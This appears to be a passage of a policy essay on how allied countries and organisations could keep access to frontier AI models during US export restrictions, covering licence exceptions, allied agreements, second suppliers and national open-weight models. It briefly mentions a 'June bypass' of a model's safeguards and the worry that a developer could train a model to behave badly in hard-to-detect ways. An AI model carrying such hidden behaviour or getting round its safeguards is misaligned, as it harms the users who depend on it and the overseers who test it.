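Commerce could decide in advance which foreign defenders would keep access during a restriction. It could do this through a license exception, a published rule that lets exporters serve certain customers without applying for a license each time. Woodward and Rogoyski urge governments to press developers for systems that could keep serving allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders after general access ends.

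A list of approved organizations would be the most precise version. Commerce issued one two weeks into the June episode, and it covered each organization's foreign employees, so nobody had to screen engineers by nationality. Adding ENISA or Swift would have taken little extra work, since Anthropic had already vetted or was negotiating with each. A list of countries would be easier to publish but less precise. If Commerce reused the list of favored allies from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, it would admit a compromised company in Seoul and exclude a sound one in Warsaw.

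Officials can also withdraw a standing permission. Lutnick kept the right to change the June list at any time, and the Treasury suspended several of its general licenses on Iran in August.

Advance notice would help even members who lose access. Anthropic says officials gave it 90 minutes' notice in June. Commerce could restrict a dangerous public model at once, since leaving it on sale for two weeks would defeat the purpose of an emergency order, and still give program members, say, 14 days to finish their scans and switch to another model. The case for cutting off vetted members immediately is much weaker, because the June bypass got around some of Fable's safeguards and members using Mythos already had fewer. Commerce would need an exception for any member it suspected of working with a hostile state.

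### An agreement among allies

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent countries negotiate for model access as they already do for energy and defense supplies. An agreement would commit the United States to published criteria, consultation before a restriction, exemptions for allies, and some remedy if it broke the agreement.

The United States would probably ask for something in return for dependable access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of the two countries' AI partnership. The Netherlands and Taiwan have something to bargain with, because ASML leads the world in the lithography machines that make advanced chips and TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. Portugal has no such industry, so it would do better to negotiate through the EU. A bank in Kenya would depend on its government finding partners with more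 to offer.

Rasser would start with a less ambitious step: governments would accept each other's security evaluations of AI models. An existing network of testing bodies from ten governments could begin this, followed by common test standards and then shared export controls. Recognizing a British test of Mythos wouldn't give a British hospital access to the model, but Washington would find it harder to justify a sudden ban on safety grounds if allied testers had examined the same safeguards.

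The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cut off access. It argues that existing export control groups are too slow because they have many members, decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists. The new group would build on a cybersecurity recognition agreement that the United States and the EU have committed to pursue, and would at least give European officials a point of contact.

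A working group that met every few months wouldn't have helped in June, when the government ordered a cutoff about a day after hearing of the bypass. To help in a case like that, the group would need on-call staff with security clearances and a rule that Commerce consult them before it acts. Consultation would cause some delay in an emergency, and the proposal doesn't explain why Washington would accept that.

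Any agreement of this kind also excludes some countries. Chatham House warned in July that a trusted-partner scheme limited to certain countries would increase fears of a security gap between those with access and those without. Brazil, for example, might fall further behind if Europe secured better terms.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Early reports counted nine governments instead of ten, and InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), which repeats the Financial Times' list, leaves out Singapore. Jacob Helberg, the American official who convened the meeting, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands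 and the European Commission to join the following week.

The declaration deals with the supply chains behind AI. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two kinds of assets that the signatories agreed to protect. One is sensitive technology, including software and know-how, that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. The other is infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications systems. The governments also proposed five working groups, on:

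- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- secure hubs for investment and supply;
- the security and resilience of AI.

A model like Mythos 5 seems to count as sensitive technology, so the declaration gives the signatories a reason to keep such models away from rivals. The declaration is much vaguer about sharing them. The signatories recognized the importance of mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies, but the published accounts describe no license exemption, notice period or right to consultation. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation without the obligations of a treaty. Any practical effect will depend on what each government does next.

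The declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American initiative that seven countries founded in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration* (2025). In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories promised only to "endeavor" to provide access for trusted partners. The State Department has said it intends to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't mean Congress has approved the money, and the fund isn't meant for model access.

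Membership in Pax Silica hasn't matched access to models so far. Of its nine partners, only Australia, India, Japan and South Korea were among the countries that the Financial Times listed as having members in Project Glasswing in June. Canada was on that list, but critics complain that Pax Silica leaves it out, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The working group on AI security could take up model access, and would be the obvious place for the Emirati government to repeat its request for a say in the controls.

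### Contracts and second suppliers

A foreign company can partly protect itself without waiting for governments. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend contracts that include notice and a transition period, where the customer can get them. These terms would help if a developer dropped a product for business reasons, but not if a government ordered it to cut off access, because no company could promise to break the law for a customer.

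They also advise organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Buying Claude from both Amazon and Google wouldn't count as using two suppliers, because the June order applied to Anthropic's models wherever customers bought them. Using two American developers gives better protection. OpenAI's models stayed available in June, but two weeks later the company limited its next model at the government's request. A supplier from another leading AI country would in practice be Chinese, and many Western banks and grid operators couldn't accept sending their code to a Chinese company.

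A reserve model is useful only if the organization has tried it. For critical work, Woodward and Rogoyski want organizations to practice switching to it regularly. For example, a security team could turn off Claude for a day each quarter, run its scans on the substitute, and compare the results. This takes some staff time, but it reveals problems such as a script that works only with one company's model. Similarly, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

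### Running a model at home

An open-weight model stored on a country's own computers would have kept working through the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that small states can afford this kind of independence, and they estimate the cost of four things these states could buy. The last column of the table shows how each would help if an American model suddenly became unavailable.

| What a small state can buy | Rough cost | Help during a sudden cutoff |
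|---|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keeps important users working, perhaps with a weaker model |
| People who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country already knows which substitute is good enough |
| An open model adapted to a national language or priority field | Under $10 million per model | Little for security unless the field is security |
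| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | None, but limits what foreign companies see |

Running a model takes hardware as well as the weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A waterworks couldn't run it, but a national cyber agency could run it for several utilities. Small countries can also share the cost, as European countries already do with supercomputers.

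Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping a lawfully obtained copy of the weights, because a government can close a download site as easily as a chat service. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asked officials to distinguish between a service that a foreign adversary controls and a public model that Americans run themselves. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week.

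China's government could also stop its companies from publishing future models, and Moonshot had already removed hacking-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers can worry about where a model comes from even when they run it in their own country, because its developer might have trained it to behave badly in ways that are hard to detect. A country would need its own testers to judge that risk.

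In August, Woodward and Rogoyski called a national capability that lags behind "a floor, not parity". The German Marshall Fund thought Chinese models were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched it on the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses, so the best open model is a much better reserve than it was in the summer. But Anthropic has since released stronger models, and nobody can guarantee that the next open model will be as close.

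Running a closed American model on a country's own computers is harder. The developer would have to export the model's weights, the kind of transfer Commerce can most clearly control, and would lose much of its ability to watch for misuse.

### Building a European model

The French bank BNP Paribas and Mistral began developing a European alternative to Mythos while the EU was still waiting for access. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reported in June that they would continue the work even after Anthropic's offer to ENISA.

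The project's chances of success depend on which capabilities it tries to match. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, reviewing code, sorting security logs and deciding which patches to install first don't require the world's strongest model. A European model a year behind the leaders could therefore do much of a bank's routine security work, though its users would need more time to separate real flaws from false alarms.

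Keeping up with the leading models would cost a country far more than staying two years behind them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI research that found the cost of a leading model's final training run had grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Better methods also halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months. On those trends, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for about $125 million in two years, but the leading model would by then cost about $12 billion.

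The trends may not last, and Woodward and Rogoyski think growth in computing power may be slowing. But the gap in equipment is already large. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, while the American company SpaceXAI has about 550,000 in one installation. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs as much power as a small city. Europe would import the chips, and its industry pays about twice the American price for electricity.

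Britain is an example of how far a rich country can get in building its own AI. It has committed £2 billion to public computing, and British companies are building a national open-weight model. But Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

The European Commission recognizes some of these limits in its July 2026 Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. According to the German Marshall Fund, the plan aims to improve Europe's ability to test models and to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced ones. Better testing indirectly supports a project like Mistral's by giving Europe people who can compare its model with American ones. Money for building technology comes from other programs, including the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package and the EU's long-term budget.

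Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a poor country would get more protection from spending on patches, passwords and monitoring than from training a model. Europe can afford to do both, but a country with a dozen security specialists probably shouldn't assign half of them to building an AI model.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, as a munition and restricted its export. Americans could use it freely at home, as Christakis notes, so the law made the same distinction between Americans and foreigners as the June order. The controls failed because researchers published the mathematics and programmers shared free software. American companies also lobbied against the controls, which the government had largely dismantled by 2000.

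William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls encouraged foreign buyers to find or build substitutes for several technologies, including encryption, night vision equipment and communications satellites. He also thinks that loose controls fail, because products sold widely end up in China and Russia, and China is now a much stronger competitor than earlier rivals were.

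The comparison with encryption works well for open-weight models, which people can copy as easily as encryption software, but poorly for Mythos. A small group of programmers could write a strong encryption program, and anyone with a copy could run it on an ordinary computer for years. Mythos customers never get a copy of the model, and building an equivalent takes a great deal of money and computing power. Commerce can therefore cut off a model like Mythos far more effectively than it could cut off encryption.

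The encryption controls also took years to collapse, which is a long time for a defender to wait. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls on models may eventually fail, but point out that a country locked out in the meantime suffers real harm. However, open models have caught up with some closed models within months, so a foreign government might reasonably expect today's restrictions to lose their force soon. It would still face the same problem with each stronger model.

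### GPS and Galileo

For years, the United States deliberately made the public GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, China and Russia spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems (Galileo, BeiDou and a revived GLONASS). Woodward and Rogoyski call this a close parallel to AI, because even America's allies didn't fully trust its assurances.

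If Europe paid for Galileo because the United States might switch off GPS, it has a stronger reason to pay for an alternative to American AI after a real shutdown. But a navigation system that gives accurate positions remains useful even when better satellites are launched. An AI model becomes outdated much faster, especially in security, where attackers also get better tools. Europe would have to keep paying for new models to keep up.

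A phone can use GPS and Galileo signals together, so losing one hardly matters. Two AI models can also back each other up, but a company has to check that the second finds the same flaws and works with the same software. A European substitute would therefore protect only companies that had prepared to switch.

The US government operates GPS, while private companies sell AI models and want to keep the revenue from foreign customers. That interest gives dependent countries some protection, but the June order overrode it within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are harder to trust than promises about GPS, because the companies have duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

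Exempting particular users from a cutoff is also much easier with AI than with GPS. A GPS satellite broadcasts to everyone below it without identifying them, while an AI developer has an account for each customer. Commerce could keep a hospital in Lyon connected while cutting off a company it suspects of spying, provided the developer had checked both beforehand.
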